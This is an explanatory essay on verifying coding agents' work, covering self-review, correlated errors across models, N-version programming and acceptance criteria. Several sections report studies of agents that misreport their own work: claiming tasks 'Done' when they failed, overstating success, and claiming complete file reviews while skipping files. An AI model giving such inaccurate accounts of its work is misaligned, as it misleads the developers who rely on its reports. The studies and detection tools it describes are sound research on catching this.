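The fresh session with only the work clearly beat a second review in the original session. It had no clear advantage over a single review there, which found nearly the same share of the errors. An earlier version of the paper reported such an advantage, but Song withdrew that conclusion after finding that one batch of records might not be unedited model output. With that batch included, the difference would still be significant. The experiment is small, and Song planted the errors, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes. If self-attribution bias is strongest on a model's real work, the original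 session may have done better here than it would in practice.

Reviewing real patches in the same session did little to improve them either. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 44 SWE-bench tasks in which an agent reviewed its patch and could revise it, with the full earlier conversation still in context. The agent had solved 33 tasks before review, 32 after an ordinary review, and 33 after a review guided by written checking procedures. On a larger set of tasks, the guided review did better, fixing eight failed patches and breaking two that had worked.

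In Song's experiment, the reviewer with the original request did no better than the one without it, and possibly worse. It found only 13% of the omissions, against 19% for the reviewer who saw just the work, which is surprising because the request should help with omissions at least. However, the request was the prompt that had produced the work, and nobody had written it as a list of conditions to check. A fresh session also cannot supply what a request leaves out. If the online shop's manager had written only "free delivery from €50", a model could read the sentence in any number of new sessions and still not find out which price the manager meant.

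## What coding agents report when they say a task is finished

When a coding agent stops work, it usually writes a final report on what it changed, what it checked and whether the task is done. A developer who left the agent to work alone may read little else before accepting the change. Anyone with the session log can check the report, because the log records the commands the agent ran, their output and its edits. Self-attribution bias may explain why an agent is too quick to believe that its code works, but a reader can find a false statement in the report without knowing what caused it.

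*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports with the logs of real sessions. In one session, a developer was seeing errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and reported, "This ensures tables exist". The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the developer objected. The routine had created no tables because it was discarding every block of database instructions that began with a comment, and every block did.

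### How often reports contain false claims

Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the log contradicts it or if it goes further than the log supports. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it. They picked 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers working in public repositories had agreed to share, and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they could not place, which left 435. One researcher checked each report against the log up to that point, and another verified the judgements.

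Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. One wrong number in a long and otherwise accurate report is enough to put it in this group, so the figure does not measure how many tasks were unfinished. The researchers could not settle some claims, and they counted a report as clean if its only doubtful claims were unsettled, so the true share of reports with an unfaithful claim could be higher. The developers were early adopters, and sessions whose code they abandoned may be missing from the collection. A company with private code and different tools could get quite different figures.

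### What the agents got wrong

Yang and colleagues used a separate sample to study the kinds of error. To find claims that were clearly wrong, they looked for cases where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. They could classify 339 such claims.

| Kind of error | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong branch |
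| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims contain two kinds of error.

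In the most common kind of overstatement, part of the work was missing. One agent, asked to put a drop-down menu on a web page, changed one form and reported that all changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. Other agents promised behaviour that failed under some condition the task included. In 56 claims, the agent took a smaller result as proof of a larger one, as with the database tables. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real application, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

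Few of these agents had made up the work they reported. The one that reported "Done" had left plenty of evidence of real effort. It had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch, but the pull request was tracking a different branch.

The 69.3% figure covers only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users soon notice when a feature an agent called finished doesn't work, but they may never question a wrong explanation of why it failed earlier. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the ones counted here.

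Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages; a tenth took more than half an hour. The recorded time covers the agent's replies and commands but not the gaps when the user was reading or testing, so it doesn't measure how much of the developer's time the false report took up. Some of it was also spent finishing the job, which would have been necessary even if the report had been accurate. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, but some of that dissatisfaction may have been with software that still didn't work rather than with the false report.

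### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

The disputed claims came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of what goes wrong between developers and coding agents. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They kept 16,118 episodes. Two human experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

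Agents reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. This was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In over a quarter of the inaccurate-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. These percentages are shares of complaints, not sessions, so they can't be compared with the 37.24% of reports. They also leave out cases where the developer fixed the code without complaining or believed a false report.

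Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code and answers that sound complete because honest reporting is harder to measure, but they did not test this. The trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a growing share of a shrinking total need not mean more false reports. The share was higher for agents that run from the command line (26.66%), which developers tend to trust with larger tasks, than for agents built into code editors (20.36%). Command-line agents made up more of the later sessions, which may explain part of the rise. Within each group, the share rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

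### False reports and unfinished work

An agent can misreport a task it finished, or accurately report that it left a task unfinished. The agent that miscounted the to-do list, for example, had done the work itself correctly, creating all four files it was supposed to add. Scoring only the finished code misses errors like this, and scoring only the report's accuracy gives full marks to an agent that accurately reports having done nothing.

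*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' reports of their work with logs of what they had done. Agents running on 12 recent models reviewed collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and described how they had scoped the review. A file counted as opened if the agent had read even one line of it. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Even if the agent had claimed a complete review in every run where it opened all the files, more than half of all claims of a complete review would have been false.

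The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed to have opened every file missed 58%, and agents that admitted skipping some files missed 77%. The last figure is the highest partly because many of the admissions came from the scenario whose defects were hardest to spot. But readers of those reports at least knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

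Smyth and colleagues built their five scenarios to test thoroughness, after finding that simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. The agents were also reviewing files instead of changing them, so the reported rates shouldn't be applied to everyday programming.

Older models also often reported success on tasks they had failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,879 failed runs in which a coding agent had attempted a task in everyday apps and recorded whether it had succeeded. The agent had recorded a success in 75.8% of them. In simulated customer service, agents wrongly told the customer that the job was done in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Advani does not attribute the lower telecom rate to the customer's check,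 because the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways and there was only one such setting.

### What an admission of failure is worth

If agents seldom admit failure, an admission of failure may be more informative than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new AI agents from written requirements or improve existing ones. They compared 61 closing reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback each coding agent had received while working. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it; a later failure of the product on a hidden test was not enough.

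The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that asserted completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

If completion claims and admissions were equally unreliable, all nine errors would fall among the completion claims about 1.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 21 admissions are too few to establish that admissions are always right. If 13% of admissions were wrong, a sample of 21 would still contain no wrong ones about one time in 20. Both calculations treat the reports as independent, although a handful of models wrote them about the same few tasks.

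The difficulty of the tasks matters more. The newly built agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden tests, so a coding agent that admitted something was missing was almost certainly right. For the same reason, the 31 completion claims that the records did not contradict do not show that 31 products worked.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, which studied the checks that ten agents ran on their first complete solution to a task, before any closing report. They recreated each solution and ran the official test on it. The solution was wrong 92.65% of the time when the agent's check had found an error, but right only 51.52% of the time when the check had found none. These tasks were hard too, which makes a check that finds an error more likely to be right.

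A team can reasonably act on an admission of failure at once, by finishing the work or sending it back, and treat a claim of success as a list of things to check. It should not be reassured by a report that admits no failure, because many of the incomplete reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues came with no admission. Admissions would lose their value if agents learned to hedge everything, so Yang and colleagues propose that evaluators mark down a report that withdraws true claims along with false ones. For example, an agent that updated six of seven buttons should report which one it missed.

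### Comparing each claim with the log

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that checks reports automatically. It uses the language model GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the four kinds of error. The model receives the whole report and the log up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out each checkable claim, looks for the relevant records, and returns a verdict with its evidence and reasons. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

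They scored both methods by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of a method's alarms that are correct with the share of the real problems it catches, and macro-F1 averages the scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%. The published percentages imply the following counts for the 2,356 claims in the test, of which 484 were unfaithful:

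| | Unfaithful claims caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| Simple request | 289 | 78 |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the simple request did not. But FaithDetector also flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a file it normally creates, because nobody had checked that the file existed.

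The gap between the two methods suggests that telling a model what kinds of false claim to look for helps, though the experiment did not test the list of errors separately from the rest of the procedure. The scores may be too high for both methods, because they measure agreement with the researchers' own annotations, which may contain some of the same mistakes. FaithDetector also checks only the agent's account of the work, which can be accurate even when the work is wrong. The online shop's agent could truthfully report that it had applied the €50 threshold to the basket price and that both its tests had passed. Its report would match the log, but customers with vouchers would still get free delivery they did not qualify for.

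## How much a second assessment adds when errors are shared

Someone who checks the online shop's code against the requirement may misread the requirement in the same way the author did. A mistake that both make is a shared error, and the assessor will not catch it. The value of a second assessment therefore depends on how good the assessor is and how much their weaknesses overlap with the author's.

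### The chance that both miss a fault

Let x stand for a kind of fault, such as a mistyped name or a misread requirement. Let a(x) be the chance that the author misses a fault of that kind, and r(x) the chance that the assessor misses it. The share of all faults that both of them miss is

E[a·r] = E[a]·E[r] + Cov(a, r)

E means the average over all kinds of fault, weighted by how common each kind is. E[a] is the share of faults that the author misses, and E[r] is the share that the assessor would miss working alone. Multiplying the two gives the share that both would miss if their weaknesses were unrelated. The covariance, Cov(a, r), corrects this figure. It is positive if the assessor tends to miss the same kinds of fault as the author, and negative if the assessor tends to catch the kinds that the author misses.

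In an invented example, half the faults in a program are slips and half are misread requirements. The author misses 20% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings, or 55% of all faults. If a second judge also missed 55%, but independently of the author, both would miss about 30% of the faults (55% of 55%).

| Second look by | Slips missed | Misreadings missed | Missed on average | Faults left after both looks |
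|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author again | 20% | 90% | 55% | 42.5% |
| An equally skilled assessor | 70% | 40% | 55% | 25% |
| A weaker assessor | 90% | 40% | 65% | 27% |
| A slightly better assessor with the author's weakness | 10% | 95% | 52.5% | 43.75% |

The equally skilled assessor does much better than the author's second pass because most of the faults left by the first pass are misreadings. The covariance of the author's and assessor's miss rates measures this advantage. The author's miss rate is 35 points below average for slips and 35 points above it for misreadings, while the assessor's is 15 points above and 15 points below. The product of these gaps is −0.35 × 0.15 = −0.0525 for both kinds of fault, which is therefore the covariance. Adding it to the product of the average miss rates, 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, gives 0.25, the share of faults that both miss.

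The weaker assessor misses more faults than the author, but far fewer remain after that assessor's check than after a second pass by the author. A team can therefore gain from an outside judge who is worse than the author, so the modest claim does not depend on the strong one. But an outside judge can also add very little. The assessor who shares the author's weakness is slightly better than the author on average, but slightly more faults remain after that assessor's check than after the author's second pass.

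The formula assumes that the assessor is equally likely to miss a fault of a given kind whether or not the author missed it. This may not hold when the assessor has read the author's explanation first, as the shop's reviewer did, or when authors recheck their own work and repeat a misreading. The 42.5% for the author's second pass is therefore probably too optimistic.

### From redundant programs to code review

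Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and use the majority output. This technique, N-version programming, works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why they often don't. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those a population of programmers might write, and defined θ(x) as the proportion that would fail on input x. The chance that two such programs both fail is E[θ²], which equals (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. Programs written by people who never speak to each other will therefore still tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

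Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under another, so a covariance replaces the variance. Because a covariance can be negative, two such programs could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently.

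*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to the search for faults in a single program, which is the situation in code review. It uses data on 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested it, from an experiment with two simulated railway-signalling programs that each had eight planted faults. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another was missed by 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers. The paper uses such figures to calculate what share of the faults different pairs would miss.

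| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their weaknesses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, even though the covariance was slightly positive on the first. Adding a second person who used the same method helped less than adding one who used a different method. Some of the faults involved a rule for labelling train routes. Signalling engineers had made mistakes with this rule in real work, both when writing labels and when independently checking other people's. The student readers missed 70% of these faults, while the testers missed 29%. The experiment was small, and the researchers calculated the results for pairs instead of observing pairs at work.

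### What an approval is worth

A team that receives an approval wants to know how likely the change is to be right. In another invented example, suppose authors hand over 1,000 changes as finished and 700 of them are right.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right changes approved | 686 (98%) | 630 (90%) |
| Wrong changes approved | 210 (70%) | 90 (30%) |
| Share of approved changes that are right | about 77% | 87.5% |
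| Right changes sent back | 14 | 70 |

Before any review, the team can be 70% confident that a change is correct. The lenient judge's approval raises this to only about 77%, because that judge approves most of the wrong changes. The strict judge's approval raises it to 87.5%, but the strict judge sends back five times as many good changes as the lenient one, and someone has to spend time confirming that they were correct.

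To measure how often an assessor approves wrong changes, the team should test it on changes that their authors believed were finished. In the earlier example, the author's own check catches most of the slips, so misreadings make up about 82% of the faults that remain. The assessor that shares the author's weakness misses 52.5% of all faults but about 80% of the faults that the author leaves. A team that tested this assessor on a general collection of faults would therefore trust its approvals too much.

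### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of whether people working separately make the same mistakes is reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

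The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, whereas the paper's statistics imply that unrelated failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot about 180°.

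Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment's "casual programming process", its small scale and what they considered inadequate testing. Avizienis expected that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

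In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a statistical test of independence. A NASA group that included one of the critics ran such a test on 20 other programs and also found that the failures were related.

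Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, but their critics may have been right that a stricter process would reduce shared errors. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner development procedures drastically reduced the number of joint failures.

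In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that extra versions reduced failures even though the programs shared errors. Groups of three programs, deciding by majority, failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. The failure counts of the individual programs imply that the groups would have failed on only about one case in a million if failures had been unrelated. Shared errors therefore made the groups fail about 40 times as often as independence would predict, but still far less often than a single program.

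### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million further cases, compared with an expected 115.

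Changing the vendor often did not change which cases failed. The researchers could compare failures in 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of them both programs failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in geometry. When asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

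Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This reduction overstates the benefit for most programs, because one bad program accounted for over half of all the failures and two better programs could always outvote it. The share that failed on at least one case fell more modestly, from about 44% of single programs to about 32% of groups of three.

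These experiments studied people and agents writing programs rather than reviewing them, so the results are indirect evidence about review. An assessor may notice a mistake in existing code even if they would have made the same one when writing it. But an assessor who shares the author's wrong idea about geometry has little reason to object to code that follows it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

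Teams that use a language model as an assessor often choose one from a different company, hoping it will have different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption using multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

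After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, where good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

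More recent results outside programming also show a large overlap in errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they predicted future events, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasts are a poor guide to code review, however, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

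*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 programming contest problems. Taking a majority vote among three programs improved reliability, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 27% of that possible gain when one model wrote all three programs, and 44% when different models wrote them. Varying the prompt hardly helped, and no combination of models beat the best single model.

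Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models were less alike, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike. The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and checked whether they chose the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests. Much of the overlap they found came from simple errors that weaker models made and the strongest avoided, such as writing programs that ran too slowly. They did not test the largest available models, so neither study settles how much the errors of two of today's best models overlap.

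*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) is closer to the assessor's task because its pairs of models judged the same statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The study tested 15 models from five families and measured how often both models in a pair accepted a false statement. To compare families, it used simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity, not from its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

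The covariance formula shows why changing model family helped so little. If two judges each accept a share p of false statements and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept p² + ρp(1 − p) of them. If each judge accepts 20%, both accept 9.8% of the false statements when the correlation is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. If each accepts only 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, both accept 4.2%. A team choosing a model to assess code should therefore look first at how many faulty changes it approves, then at which company made it. Adding more models is not an easy fix. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading models together provided about as much independent information as two votes.

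A human and a model may differ more in their errors than two models do. Almeida and colleagues compared programs by 14 models with programs that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were common. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input. Similarly, a fault survives review only when both author and assessor miss it. Pairs of one human and one AI program usually did best. On a problem about factorials, with programs that failed on average once in 100,000 inputs, human pairs failed 212 times less often than single programs, AI pairs 119 times and mixed pairs 407 times.

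Even the mixed pairs fell far short of the 100,000-fold improvement that unrelated failures would have given. But on another problem, some groups of mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures were unrelated, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. The study covered only three small problems, and its estimates for very reliable programs can depend heavily on a single fault. The human programs were also written without AI, so programmers who now write and review code with a model's help may share more of its mistakes.

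## Turning requirements into criteria an assessor can check

An assessor whose weaknesses differ from the author's still needs something to compare the change with. Given only the code, an assessor can judge whether it is readable, handles errors sensibly and has functions that do what their names suggest. A change that implements only half a feature can pass that inspection if that half is well written.

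Omissions are a common kind of fault. In *Field Studies on Resilience*, Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues classified 668 faults that developers had corrected in 12 open-source programs after release. In 64.2%, something was missing from the code, such as a condition or a function call. Another 33.1% involved incorrect code, and 2.7% involved unnecessary code. Many of the omissions were a line or two long. The researchers assumed that each program's requirements were correct, so the figures exclude features that nobody had thought to ask for.

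A pull request lists only the lines that changed, so it does little to expose an omission. In Song's experiment, having the original request did not help the reviewer find omissions either, but nobody had turned the request into conditions to check.

### From a request to a verdict

Suppose the online shop's manager asks a coding agent to "let customers cancel an order until we ship it". Somebody has to work out which behaviours this implies. One way is to list what the shop has done by the time an order exists. It has taken the customer's money, reserved the goods, marked any voucher as used and put the order on the warehouse's packing list. Cancelling presumably has to undo all four. It should fail if the parcel has gone or the order belongs to somebody else.

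The exercise also shows that "ship" is ambiguous. It could mean when the warehouse prints a label or when the courier collects the parcel. The manager chooses collection. If nobody had raised the point, the agent would have made the choice without telling anyone.

The next step is to write acceptance criteria, which break the stated requirements into conditions that an assessor can judge one at a time. A usable criterion gives a situation, an action and an expected result. For example, "a customer who paid €52 by card gets exactly €52 back on that card" leaves much less to opinion than "refunds work properly". Criteria also work better when they describe what a customer or the warehouse would observe rather than how the code should produce it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which examines flaws in coding benchmarks, warns that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because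 developers wrote them to validate one specific change. A criterion that prescribes the method is too strict in the same way and could fail a good solution.

The assessor decides what evidence would show whether each criterion is met, preferably before reading the author's account. The assessor can judge a criterion as met, not met or not shown.

| Situation and expected result | Evidence that would settle it | What the assessor finds | Verdict |
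|---|---|---|---|
| The courier has not collected the order: cancelling takes it off the packing list | Cancel an order and look at the list | The order has gone from the list | Met |
| The customer paid €52 by card: exactly €52 goes back to that card | A refund record from the payment company's test system | Only the agent's own test, which uses a stand-in for the payment company | Not shown |
| The order contained the last item in stock: another customer can buy it | Cancel, then buy the item | The item is on sale again | Met |
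| The customer used a single-use voucher: the voucher works again | Cancel, then try the voucher | The shop rejects it as already used | Not met |
| The courier has the parcel: the shop refuses to cancel and refunds nothing | Record the collection, then try to cancel | The shop refuses | Met |
| The order belongs to someone else: the shop refuses to cancel it | Log in as another customer and try | The shop refuses | Met |

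The agent left out vouchers. Every line it wrote may be correct, but the code that marks a voucher as used is in a file it never opened. Someone reading the pull request would see sensible steps for the packing list, the refund and the stock, and nothing that looked wrong. The fourth row shows the omission because the manager's side of the comparison mentions vouchers.

The refund may work, but the agent tested it against a stand-in that always reports success, so the test can't reveal a problem with the real payment company. The author should respond to "not shown" with more evidence and to "not met" with a fix. A team that treats "not shown" as "met" rewards authors for supplying weak evidence. The team also shouldn't average the verdicts, because four out of six can look like a respectable score even when the feature takes customers' vouchers.

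### Acceptance criteria and the definition of done

Shore and Warden (2021), in *Done Done*, imagine a programmer who announces that a feature is finished. A colleague wants to show it to clients but learns that the programmer has only typed the code, and has not yet tested it or combined it with the rest of the program. To avoid this, many teams agree on a definition of done, a checklist that applies to every change. It might require passing tests, up-to-date documentation and a review by a colleague. Acceptance criteria are specific to one change, as the voucher rule is to the cancellation feature.

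A general definition of done and a feature's acceptance criteria cannot replace each other. Microsoft's *Definition of Done* includes meeting the acceptance criteria as one of eleven sample items for a feature. Adobe's *Definition of done*, which covers the company's e-commerce software, tells the reviewer to check the original acceptance criteria as well as the general list. The shop's cancellation feature could satisfy a general list without meeting its acceptance criteria, because it runs, its tests pass, and its documentation describes what it does.

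AI agents often fail in the opposite way, by writing code that behaves correctly but falls short of a project's general standards. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has studied this twice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had each taken the people who maintain the projects between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the original programmers' tests, and passed all of those tests in 38% of its runs.

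METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's changes, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. One of the four lacked some core functionality, three had poor documentation, and all four came with inadequate tests of their own. METR estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. Four changes is a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually high standards. Still, a definition of done would have included most of the missing work.

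METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used real maintainers and many more changes. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers, without knowing which changes were by humans and which by models. The projects had merged all 47 human changes years before, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 68% of them.

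METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

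The agents were at a disadvantage in some ways. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and a maintainer may have recognised some of the human changes. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. However, METR also helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The study is therefore poor evidence about what agents can achieve, but good evidence that passing the benchmark's tests was a weak substitute for meeting the maintainers' standard.

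The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so their objections mostly concerned the final details. The 68% may partly reflect standards that had shifted since the projects merged those changes, and the maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks. But part of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste, and an author can't aim at a standard that varies with the reviewer. Writing the standard down would reduce that variation but not remove it.

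### Verification, validation and traceability

Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a thing was built as specified, from validation, checking that it is what people wanted. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from a book on industrial accidents, describes a site that relied on its water supply for fighting fires. An alarm was supposed to sound if the pressure fell, so that staff could arrange another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm detected low pressure, as specified, but its designers had wanted it to detect that there was no water.

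The shop could make the same kind of mistake. Perhaps the manager wanted the cancellation feature because too many customers were calling about their orders. If most of them only want to correct an address, the agent could meet all six criteria and customers would keep calling. An assessor can verify the change against the criteria, but validating it requires someone who knows its purpose. Shore and Warden therefore want customers to confirm that the software meets their expectations, and Microsoft lists a sign-off by the product owner, who decides what the team should build.

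Traceability helps with verification by keeping a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Mobility Engineering's *Improving Software Reliability in Satellite and Spacecraft Applications* describes such a record, called a traceability matrix, and notes that the aviation standard DO-178B promotes documented links of this kind. In the shop's matrix, the voucher row would have no code or test beside it, which would reveal an omission that the pull request doesn't show. Reading the matrix from code to requirements also reveals code with no linked requirement, which may be something nobody asked for.

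An empty cell is more informative than a full one, because the test in a full cell may prove very little, as in the refund row. Assessors who only confirm that every row has an entry repeat the error of Knight Capital's compliance department, which checked the firm's controls against a list of its existing controls.

### Requirements that are missing, wrong or silent

An assessment based on a list of criteria will have the same faults as the list. The shop's six criteria don't cover what should happen if the payment company doesn't respond. The agent's code might cancel the order and then request the refund. If that request is lost, the customer has neither the goods nor the money, but the change still meets any criterion that applies only when the connection works.

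The best-known evidence that such gaps matter is Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of software errors in NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises the study. Engineers had found 87 safety-related errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's late in testing. Lutz traced each fault in the code to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the development process that had made the mistake likely. When the software did the wrong thing, omitted an operation or used a wrong limit, the main cause was that people had missed or misunderstood a requirement.

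Nearly half of those failures of recognition involved requirements that nobody had identified. An independent assessor may catch a misread requirement but cannot check the code against one that nobody wrote down.

By contrast, *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2016), a later study of another large NASA mission, found that requirement faults were among the three most common types but did not dominate. The study analysed 2,500 reports, collected over ten years, of software that did not conform to its requirements. Faulty code caused almost half of the safety-critical failures and 53% of the problems that staff discovered in orbit.

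The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2012) explain in *Exploring the missing link* that the mission's analysts chose a single root cause for each failure from a fixed list. If a programmer misunderstood a requirement and coded the wrong limit, the mistake could count as a coding fault in the analysts' records and as a requirements error in Lutz's. The repairs also suggest this overlap, since staff changed the requirements in response to 39% of the 2,500 reports, and both requirements and code in response to another 14%. It is safer to say that requirements contribute to a large share of serious faults than that they cause most of them.

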